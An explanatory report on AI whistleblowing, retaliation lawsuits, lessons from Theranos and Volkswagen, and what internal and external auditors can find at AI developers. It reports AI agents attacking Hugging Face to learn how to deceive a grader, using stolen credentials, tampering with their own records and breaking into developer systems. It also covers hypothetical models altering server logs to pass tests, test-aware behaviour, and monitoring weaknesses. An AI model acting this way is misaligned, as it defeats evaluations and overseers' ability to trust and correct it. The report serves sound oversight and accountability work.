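Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in California on 9 June 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Kim had joined in 2024 and later led research tooling for Grok, the company's chatbot. He claims that Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and a co-founder of xAI, abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety.

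*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler, alleges that Ba repeatedly rejected Kim's requests for safeguards even though Musk expected the company to follow the law and test its models properly. Most of the concerns it describes were about Grok's bias, hateful output and the risk that it would help people make weapons.

According to the complaint, Ba misrepresented aspects of the model Grok Code 1 in or around August 2025 to avoid safety testing that EU law required. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* adds that Ba allegedly preferred to release a riskier model than one that performed worse. If the complaint is accurate, the misrepresentation was more drastic than inflating a score and harder for a colleague to detect, because a skipped test leaves no transcripts. The allegation may not help Kim much in court, since California's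 general whistleblower statute covers breaches of state and federal law, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

These claims come from one side, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Ba has since left xAI. Kim filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market launch, possibly because bad publicity could hurt the company most then, but the timing has no bearing on whether his account is accurate.

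The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, in early January for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and doubted that OpenAI could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her case had little to do with evaluations. Unlike an alleged leak, the conduct OpenAI cited was separate from her warnings, so a court could examine the two independently.

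### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A dismissed employee has to show that her dismissal was connected to her report, and the company holds most of the documents that could show this. At an AI developer, the report itself often contains confidential information. An engineer who warns that a new design will weaken monitoring has to describe the design, and someone who reports the 40 copied answers has to discuss the transcripts and the test environment. An employee who explains a serious concern to an outside expert therefore comes close to breaching confidentiality, and an employer that wants to dismiss her may well find a genuine breach.

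Secrecy also gives the company a reason not to explain itself. OpenAI could hardly describe in detail what the three researchers allegedly shared without revealing some of it or confirming a leaked account. But a company without good evidence of a leak could give the same reason, and outsiders would be unable to tell the difference.

It is tempting to infer retaliation from the fact that the dismissed people were all outspoken. Suppose that 5% of a company's researchers have raised safety concerns. If the company dismissed three researchers at random, the chance that all three had raised concerns would be about one in 8,000 (0.05 cubed). But a leak investigation doesn't choose at random. It starts with people who knew the secret and regularly talked to outsiders, and in a leak about monitoring, many of those will be safety researchers. If there are 20 such people and 15 of them have raised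 concerns, the chance for three picked from that group is

(15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18) ≈ 40%

These numbers are invented, but they show how an honest investigation could easily identify three outspoken people. A comparison with other staff would be much better evidence. If many employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated these three differently.

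The timing of a dismissal can also help explain it. Kim's dismissal just before a safety presentation suggests a link, unless xAI can show that it had already decided to let him go. The OpenAI dismissals came a month after The Information's article and five weeks after METR's report, so their timing fits either explanation.

Written reasons would let a court see whether the employer's explanation changed later, which can be a sign of pretext. OpenAI has broadened its public explanation to say that the breaches were repeated, but the explanation has always been about the handling of information.

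Whether a disclosure is protected also depends on who receives it, and Californian law does not cover those made to outside safety organisations. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thinks it probably shouldn't, but he declined to judge the dismissals until more facts emerged.

The three researchers might still have a claim, because they had also raised their concerns inside OpenAI. But urging the company to join an industry agreement is not the same as reporting a violation or a specific danger. They would also need evidence that these internal discussions, and not just their contacts with Greenblatt, contributed to the dismissals.

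### Resigning in public

An employee who resigns before speaking does not have to prove retaliation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which shocked him. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, giving up money he would have earned by staying. OpenAI's old exit agreements, by contrast, had threatened what employees had already earned.

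Coxon's warning spread widely, and soon afterwards Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI research so that safety work can catch up. His resignation probably helped, but they were also under pressure from a July letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for such a slowdown. Signing alongside so many colleagues was probably less risky than speaking alone, though Wang, who coined the term "pacing" and signed the letter, later lost her job.

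In 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Neither he nor Coxon alleged that anyone had falsified a test.

Public resignation works better for a broad warning than for a report of a gamed evaluation. Coxon could explain his fears without revealing secrets because METR's report was already public. A former employee who claims that a company's reported score of 95% should have been 80% needs to show people the evaluation runs, but she no longer has them and may not describe them. Without the runs, readers have little more evidence than the anonymous post about Llama 4 gave them. She has also lost the access she would need to answer the company's reply.

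### Help from outside organisations

AIWI, the nonprofit that campaigns for published reporting policies, runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders who are unsure whether a problem is serious. They can ask independent experts a question anonymously and without sharing confidential information. The engineer who found the altered server logs could ask whether a run in which a model opens a forbidden file should ever count as a pass, without naming the model or the company. The answer might keep her from making a mistaken report, or convince her that the problem was worth the risk of reporting. But the experts would have only her description, so they couldn't check whether she had read the transcripts correctly.

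Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers co-founded by Amber Scorah, offers legal support and an encrypted "digital safe". An insider can deposit an account of what she has seen and leave it there until someone else at the same company deposits a similar one. People who come forward together are more credible than one person alone and harder for their employer to single out.

This method works better when more people know about the problem. If each witness independently has a 20% chance of making a deposit, the chance that at least two do so is about 93% with 20 witnesses. It is only 26% with five, the number of people who had reason to read the transcripts in an earlier example. The safe is therefore more likely to produce a match for a practice that a whole department knows about than for a handful of manipulated runs.

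In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Scorah and the AI researcher Alex Turner (2026) argue that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to share. They point out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The dismissals contrast sharply with that commitment, although an agreement to admit auditors does not authorise every employee to decide what the auditors may see.

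Contacting a support organisation carries some of the same risk as contacting a safety group, because both are private third parties. An insider is safer if she reveals nothing confidential until she has found a lawyer. Using her own phone is sensible but does not fully protect her. OpenAI's investigators asked to see personal phones, and an employee who refuses such a request may seem to be hiding something.

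## Does internal reporting expose falsified tests in other industries?

The known AI cases are too few to show how often an internal report corrects a false result. Many became public only because a warning failed or the person who gave it lost their job, and the reasons for the dismissals at OpenAI and xAI are still disputed. Other industries offer more evidence, including hotline records, fraud lawsuits and criminal cases in which prosecutors established who knew what.

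### Companies with busy hotlines

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal reporting, analysed nearly two million reports made inside more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data came from NAVEX, which also handles Anthropic's anonymous reports. NAVEX did not share names or the text of the reports, so the researchers could not judge individual complaints. They measured how actively each firm's staff used the system, based on how many employees reported and how much information they gave (Ethical Systems, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*). They then looked at the lawsuits and settlements that followed.

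The figures below come from *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' own summary of an earlier draft that covered just over 900 firms. They compare firms that differ by one standard deviation in their use of the system, roughly the difference between an average firm and one that clearly uses it more.

| Period | Pending lawsuits at the busier firm | Total settlements at the busier firm |
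|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

It may seem odd that firms with more complaints face fewer lawsuits. But the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = problems × share of problems that staff report

Suppose one firm has 50 problems and its staff report 60% of them, while another has 80 problems and its staff report 15%. The first firm receives 30 reports and the second 12. Managers don't hear about 20 problems at the first firm and 68 at the second, any of which could end in court. A high count can therefore mean that staff trust the system, but it can also mean that the firm is badly run, and the count alone doesn't show which.

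Stubben and Welch argue that if the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems, firms with more reports would face more lawsuits. This is a good reason not to treat a high count as a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Firms with active reporting systems were also more profitable and better governed, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The study compares more active systems with less active ones, so it cannot show what would happen to a firm without a system.

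Most of the reports had little to do with falsified results. The largest group concerned human resources, according to an interview with Welch described by JD Supra. One finding closer to evaluation gaming is that firms whose accounts showed more signs of earnings management (adjusting the books to make profits look better) used their reporting systems less. Managers who adjust the numbers may not promote the hotline, or an active hotline may discourage such adjustments, and the data fit both explanations.

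In a *Harvard Business Review* article, Welch and Stubben (2020) add that second-hand reports were, on average, more useful than first-hand ones for avoiding lawsuits and fines. People tend to report their own minor grievances first-hand, while second-hand reports more often accuse a colleague of something serious. At an AI developer, an engineer might hear over lunch that a team had counted 30 tampered runs as passes. She would have no transcripts to attach. If a compliance officer dismissed her report as hearsay, the company could miss its only warning.

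### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on frauds that a company's own controls did not expose is from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. After removing smaller companies, foreign companies and suits that looked frivolous, they had 216 alleged frauds. The frauds are "alleged" because the companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing. For each case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which started the chain of events, rather than the famous whistleblower Sherron Watkins.

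In about a third of the cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed the largest share of the other 152, at 17%, or about 26 cases. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The figure of 19% also cited for employees comes from a draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007). The true share for employees may be higher, because the researchers could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist.

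Dyck and colleagues explain the result partly by the fact that an employee may learn about a fraud simply by doing her job, while an investor or the SEC has to search for it. Financial rewards also matter. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act often lets a whistleblower collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for other industry features. By contrast, they found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect. This is a discouraging precedent for California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI bill, which both offer protection without a reward, although the researchers had only a couple of years of data after Sarbanes-Oxley passed.

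Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Among outside auditors, half of those who revealed a client's fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out in another way. An external evaluator that depends on an AI developer for access has a similar reason to be careful.

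Insiders can also help after an investigation has begun. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes 148 whistleblower complaints to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, only 13 of which came before the regulators' own inquiry. The employees probably spoke up earlier than this suggests, because OSHA handles retaliation complaints, which people normally file after being punished for reporting something. The resulting paper, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), links whistleblower involvement to larger penalties and longer prison sentences. This may be because whistleblowers helped to prove the cases, or because the worst frauds produced more whistleblowers.

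*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found that financial misreporting fell at firms after an employee's allegation, compared with similar firms, and stayed lower for at least two years.

This evidence doesn't give a success rate for internal reports. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out frauds that nobody caught and frauds that someone stopped before the public heard of them. Their 216 cases therefore miss any fraud that internal reporting stopped that early.

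### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) presents a dataset of whistleblower cases made with AI policy in mind. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, but none is about AI. Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

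At least 90% of the thirty whistleblowers were insiders, and about four in five of these were mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and the other half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

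Seventeen of the thirty whistleblowers clearly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the paper puts the rate at 57% to 67%. Between six and nine lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17%. Erin Brockovich, one of those it helped, earned $2.5 million from her case against a power company and became a well-known campaigner.

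These numbers don't show that internal reports usually fail. Beri and Baker included only people whose reports eventually had an effect. The lists also favour famous cases, and a report that a manager acts on within a week rarely becomes well known. The even split between internal and external first reports could also be very far from the usual pattern. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 whistleblowers first report internally and 100 first report externally. If 1% of the first group and 9% of the second become well known, the lists will contain nine of each.

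A comparison with Dyck and colleagues' fraud study shows that this bias is real. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases sought anonymity, while 45% of those in the fraud study did not give their names. Beri and Baker think their low figure is partly due to the lists, because a named person makes a better news story. Their dataset is more useful for showing how a case develops after the first report fails. For example, the gradual move towards outside recipients also appears in research that did not rely on famous cases.

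### Theranos

Theranos was an American start-up, once valued at $9 billion, that claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Two young employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, noticed that the results were unreliable. Cheung took her concerns to Sunny Balwani, the company's president, who ran the laboratory. She later testified that he essentially responded, "What makes you think you're qualified to make these calls?" He also told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to keep her job, according to MassDevice. She then raised the matter, through Tyler, with his grandfather George Shultz, a former Secretary of State who sat on the board.

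Tyler Shultz had also complained outside the company. In 2014 he sent an anonymous complaint to the New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing programme in which Theranos took part (Longreads, 2016). Such programmes send a laboratory samples and check its results, much as a benchmark checks a model's answers. He alleged that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Warning his grandfather strained their relationship and did not stop the testing.

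The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, unrelated to the law firm mentioned earlier) is the federal regulator for clinical laboratories. It issues the certificates laboratories need, and it can inspect them and enforce the rules, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Therano-no*. An apparently routine inspection in December 2013 found several problems, which Theranos said it quickly fixed, according to Fortune (2016). The next inspection went much further. By then, two former employees had filed complaints with the government, as Weiss reports in *Health Regulators Are Investigating Theranos's Blood Test Technology*, and the *Wall Street Journal* had published doubts about the devices. In its later letter on sanctions, CMS called the inspection, which ended on 23 December 2015, a "recertification and complaint survey".

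CMS inspectors reported that the devices had often failed Theranos's own accuracy requirements, including on a test that helps detect cancer (KFF Health News, *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*). In January 2016, CMS told the company that its practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy" (Reuters).

The inspection did not confirm everything that insiders had alleged. Theranos pointed out in a statement that CMS had made no findings on claims that the company cheated in proficiency testing or that an employee deleted quality-control data. That does not clear the company, but it illustrates how much easier it is for an inspector to show that a device gives bad results than that somebody falsified a test. Juries later convicted Balwani and the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud, and the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) upheld the convictions. Holmes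 had argued that Cheung's testimony about the unreliable devices was improper expert opinion. The judges disagreed because a layperson could reach the same conclusion (CBS News). That also answers Balwani's question about Cheung's qualifications.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a sound emissions test because their software detected when they were being tested. In 2006 the company's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market and soon realised that it could not both meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers. The official test runs a car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. The engineers wrote software that detected this pattern and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees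 to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes this history and what staff knew.

According to the charges, staff disagreed about the project at an early meeting, but the head of engine development authorised it. In July 2012 engineers met two senior managers about cars whose hardware was failing. The engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They explained the software to the managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 engineers improved the software so that cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test.

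The Volkswagen case is an extreme version of the bug report described earlier, where engineers repair a fault and the false claim survives, because here the repair made the cheating work better. The engineers may never have meant to complain about the cheating, since they were describing a hardware fault and some had helped to build the software. People who took part in misconduct do sometimes report it (at least 20% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had taken part), but they risk punishment for their own role.

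The cheating came to light because outsiders tested the cars on the road. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements, commissioned by a nonprofit, that showed far higher emissions on the road than in laboratory tests, but they did not know the cause. For the next 18 months, regulators asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests, while Volkswagen's staff supplied data that pointed to innocent technical faults. The company admitted cheating in September 2015. An engineer who gave regulators the software's specification could have saved them most of that time.

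### What made the difference

At both Theranos and Volkswagen, the warning reached senior people but failed. They were responsible for the product and would have had to stop selling it. Balwani ran the laboratory whose results Cheung questioned, and the Volkswagen managers were in charge of engine development and product safety. A hotline to an independent compliance office might have helped Cheung more than it would have helped the Volkswagen engineers, whose superiors had approved the cheating years before.

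The outside route worked at Theranos because the regulator could enter the laboratory and read its records, and because former employees had told it about problems there. The earlier inspection suggests that the right of entry was not enough on its own, though press coverage in 2015 also put pressure on CMS. Exposing Volkswagen did not require an informant at the start, since anyone could put measuring equipment in a car and drive it. But the regulator still needed leverage to get answers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had it because Volkswagen could not legally sell cars in the United States without an EPA certificate.

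### How far the comparison with AI holds

As at these companies, staff at AI developers see the failed runs before anyone else, a good result helps to sell the product, and the manager who hears a complaint may have promised that result to others. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's software did. But Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to do this, while a model may learn to do it in training without anyone intending it, and employees cannot report the behaviour if none of them know about it.

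The most important difference is the legal standard. Federal law limited nitrogen oxide emissions and set the procedure for measuring them. Manufacturers had to describe any device that altered the emission controls. The plea agreement published by the Department of Justice explains that, in essence, such a device was illegal if it weakened the controls in normal driving, unless the engine needed this to start or to avoid damage. An engineer who knew about the software could therefore compare it with a written rule. A laboratory worker at Theranos could do much the same with a failed quality check.

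Many AI evaluations have no such rule. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating runs, and no law required a particular method. An employee may be right to object to a developer's choice but unable to name a rule the company broke. Beri and Baker warn that violations of AI regulations may not be clear-cut, and they suggest that a government whistleblower office should advise people on whether they have reasonable cause to report.

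A legal standard can hold each company to limits it sets for itself. The inspectors at Theranos compared the devices with accuracy limits that the company had chosen. SB 53 similarly forbids large developers to make false statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. This gives an employee a definite standard to cite, provided the framework specifies which test the model must pass and how to count a run in which the model cheats. A developer can avoid setting such a standard by writing a vague framework, but a laboratory subject to federal quality rules cannot do so as easily.

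Even detailed regulation leaves gaps. At a conference of laboratory scientists, Tyler Shultz called for an end to the "loophole" for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs for its own use (Dark Daily, 2022). Theranos had used it to offer tests to patients without the review normally needed for a device sold to other laboratories.

AI is also harder to check from outside. Researchers can test a released model, as the university tested the cars, and comparing Llama 4's leaderboard entry with the public version was a simple check of this kind. But they cannot test a research model that never leaves the company unless the developer gives them access.

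## What can external auditors find that internal checks cannot, and the reverse?

A developer normally decides who may examine a research model that it uses only internally. It can rely on its own staff, invite outsiders for a few days, or let them work in its offices for months. A law can also require an audit. These arrangements differ in what the reviewers can see and who receives their findings.

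### Who checks, and for whom

The company's own safety team does most of the checking, by testing models and reading transcripts. Its members know the tests well, but they report to managers who also want to release the model. If the engineer who found the 30 altered server logs worked on such a team, her findings would go to the same managers as the launch plan.

Internal audit is a separate department that examines whether a company's risk management works. It reports to the board of directors, usually through the audit committee, and is independent of the executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed that AI developers adopt this arrangement, which is common among listed companies, especially banks. Outside directors work part time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust the chief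 risk officer's estimate of a risk. For example, the auditors could ask why the company had skipped a test, or sit in on discussions of results and challenge convenient interpretations.

Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could take their concerns to internal audit, though he acknowledges that this is not a typical role for it. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer could go to auditors who do not answer to that lead, and confidentiality would be less of a problem because the auditors work for the same company. The auditors could then take the case to the board. At OpenAI, this would give staff a route to the board that does not go through Compliance, which decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's committee.

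Schuett concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer. When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit department.

Outsiders can audit a developer under several arrangements. A paid external evaluator tests a model under contract with the developer and answers to it as a client. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works in the developer's offices with its internal tools. A statutory auditor carries out a legally required audit, as accountants do for public companies, and answers to the parties named in the statute.

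The table describes the usual position under each arrangement, though individual agreements and laws vary a good deal.

| | Safety team | Internal audit | Paid external evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Statutory auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to transcripts | Nearly full | Full, if the board insists | Whatever the developer supplies | Broad, with exclusions | Whatever the law grants |
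| Knowledge of discarded runs | Often first-hand | Can search company records | Little, unless someone tells them | Can learn from records and staff | Can demand records, if the law allows |
| Independence | Low | Moderate | Moderate, since the client pays | Fairly high, but the developer controls access | High, if the company does not choose the auditor |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Weeks | Weeks | Days to months | Months, often once a year |
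| Technical context | High | Varies | High for their own tests | High after some weeks | Varies |
| Power to compel | None over managers | The board's authority | Only the contract | Only the access agreement | Legal, within the statute |
| Freedom to publish | Needs the company's approval | Reports to the board, not the public | Depends on the contract | Ranges from full review to narrow redactions | Set by law |

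Knowledge of discarded runs matters most for result manipulation, and the people most likely to have it have the least freedom to publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test of how much outsiders can learn at a developer. METR published its view of the access such an investigation needs on 28 July 2026 and reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. The left column below follows The Decoder's summary of METR's proposal, and the right column gives the terms of the agreement as Wijk and colleagues describe them.

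| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 with written reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
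| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, so its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that helped prepare the attack but left none of those signs. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search for use of the agents' message board.

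The investigators then checked whether the set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. This was much better evidence than an assurance from OpenAI that it had handed everything over.

The external auditors' main addition to OpenAI's account was a different explanation of the motive, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the grader worked. A developer needs to know the motive to prevent a repeat, because hiding the benchmark's solutions would not stop agents that are trying to deceive the grader. The auditors also described how one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and how some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results might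 help the rest. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records.

The two accounts do not fully confirm each other, because OpenAI based its report partly on the outside investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Their report contains little that directly answers whether something similar could happen again.

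The investigators also had to rely on AI because there was too much material for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need over 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

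More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the model but could not rule them out. Another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI could have given it secure access to the transcripts.

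OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. For example, it allowed the public report to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version quoted over 100. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. This statement is useful because it commits the investigators to a claim that would damage them if it proved false, but it doesn't cover evidence they never received.

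Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites the short visits and unreliable analysis as reasons not to regard the study as complete. The investigators would probably agree, since they published most of these limitations themselves. They also disclose a conflict that is harder to measure, which is that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

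### Two inflated scores

In the earlier example of selective publication, a developer tested twenty equally good variants, each with an expected score of 70%, and published the best score of nearly 74%. Suppose an outside evaluator reruns the published model on the same test and gets 70%. Luck moves each score by about two points, so the difference between two honest scores has a standard deviation of

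√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

The published score is 3.7 points higher than the rerun, or about 1.3 standard deviations. A developer that had tested only one variant would see a drop at least that large about 9% of the time. More reruns would show that the model's true score is 70%, but a single honest test would still have had about a 3% chance of scoring as high as the published figure. Reruns can therefore correct the score, but they don't show whether the developer chose among variants or got a lucky result from a single test.

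Someone inside the company could check the records of computing jobs to see whether it tested many variants of a model and reported only the best. If the records list twenty variants and the published results mention one, the company would need to explain the other nineteen. The safety team could check this in an afternoon, but it may regard choosing the best variant as normal practice. Internal auditors could also check, as could an embedded evaluator whose agreement covers the job records, but a paid evaluator who receives only the finished model could not.

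The case of the altered server logs is different, because the evidence is in the transcripts of the published test. The model passed 190 of 200 tests and tampered with the log in 30 of those passes. If an auditor reads twenty of the passing transcripts, chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one altered log is

1 − C(160, 20) / C(190, 20) ≈ 97%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An auditor therefore does not need access to everything. But the calculation fails if the company chooses the twenty transcripts, and if only two of the 190 runs were altered, the chance drops to 20%. The auditor must also recognise the tampering, which is easier for someone who knows how the server normally behaves.

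An outside evaluator could also check whether the developer's test was sound by running its own version, with tasks the developer has never used in training and a log the model cannot reach. This would not show whether managers knew about the 30 runs when they published the 95% figure. Evidence of that would come from messages and interviews, which the board's auditors can normally request but outside evaluators often cannot.

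### What the developers promised and delivered

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

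Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, but not reveal what was redacted. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. The restriction on architecture could matter a great deal, since a new architecture was one reason for concern about monitoring GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

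METR is the only organisation with this level of access. There are two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The public therefore has less assurance about those weapons than about the subjects METR reviews, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

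METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work for about a year. For one review, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR could compare the public version with an unredacted one. It found the evidence generally clearly presented, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later, so in this case METR did not lose its role as a reviewer after criticizing the company publicly.

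OpenAI moved more slowly. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing its system for monitoring agents and found a number of new weaknesses, according to the October entry in METR's *Updates*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff it meets |
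| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training, using interpretability | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, with some findings published |

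The descriptions of the work come mainly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and most of the terms come from Mother Jones. Transluce's pilot is the most relevant to evaluation gaming. Its staff will investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They could find that a test with a good score measures the wrong thing, and they may notice this before the test's designers do.

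OpenAI says the assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is considerably more than outsiders usually get. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. The critics are right about the gap, because an employee does not normally need the company's approval for each colleague she talks to. The pilot can still expand, and OpenAI has said that longer engagements will follow.

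OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which it had signed on 29 September. One of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, although Koch and his co-authors note that President Trump called it "morally binding". A company could claim to have complied by choosing a friendly auditor and giving it a trivial question.

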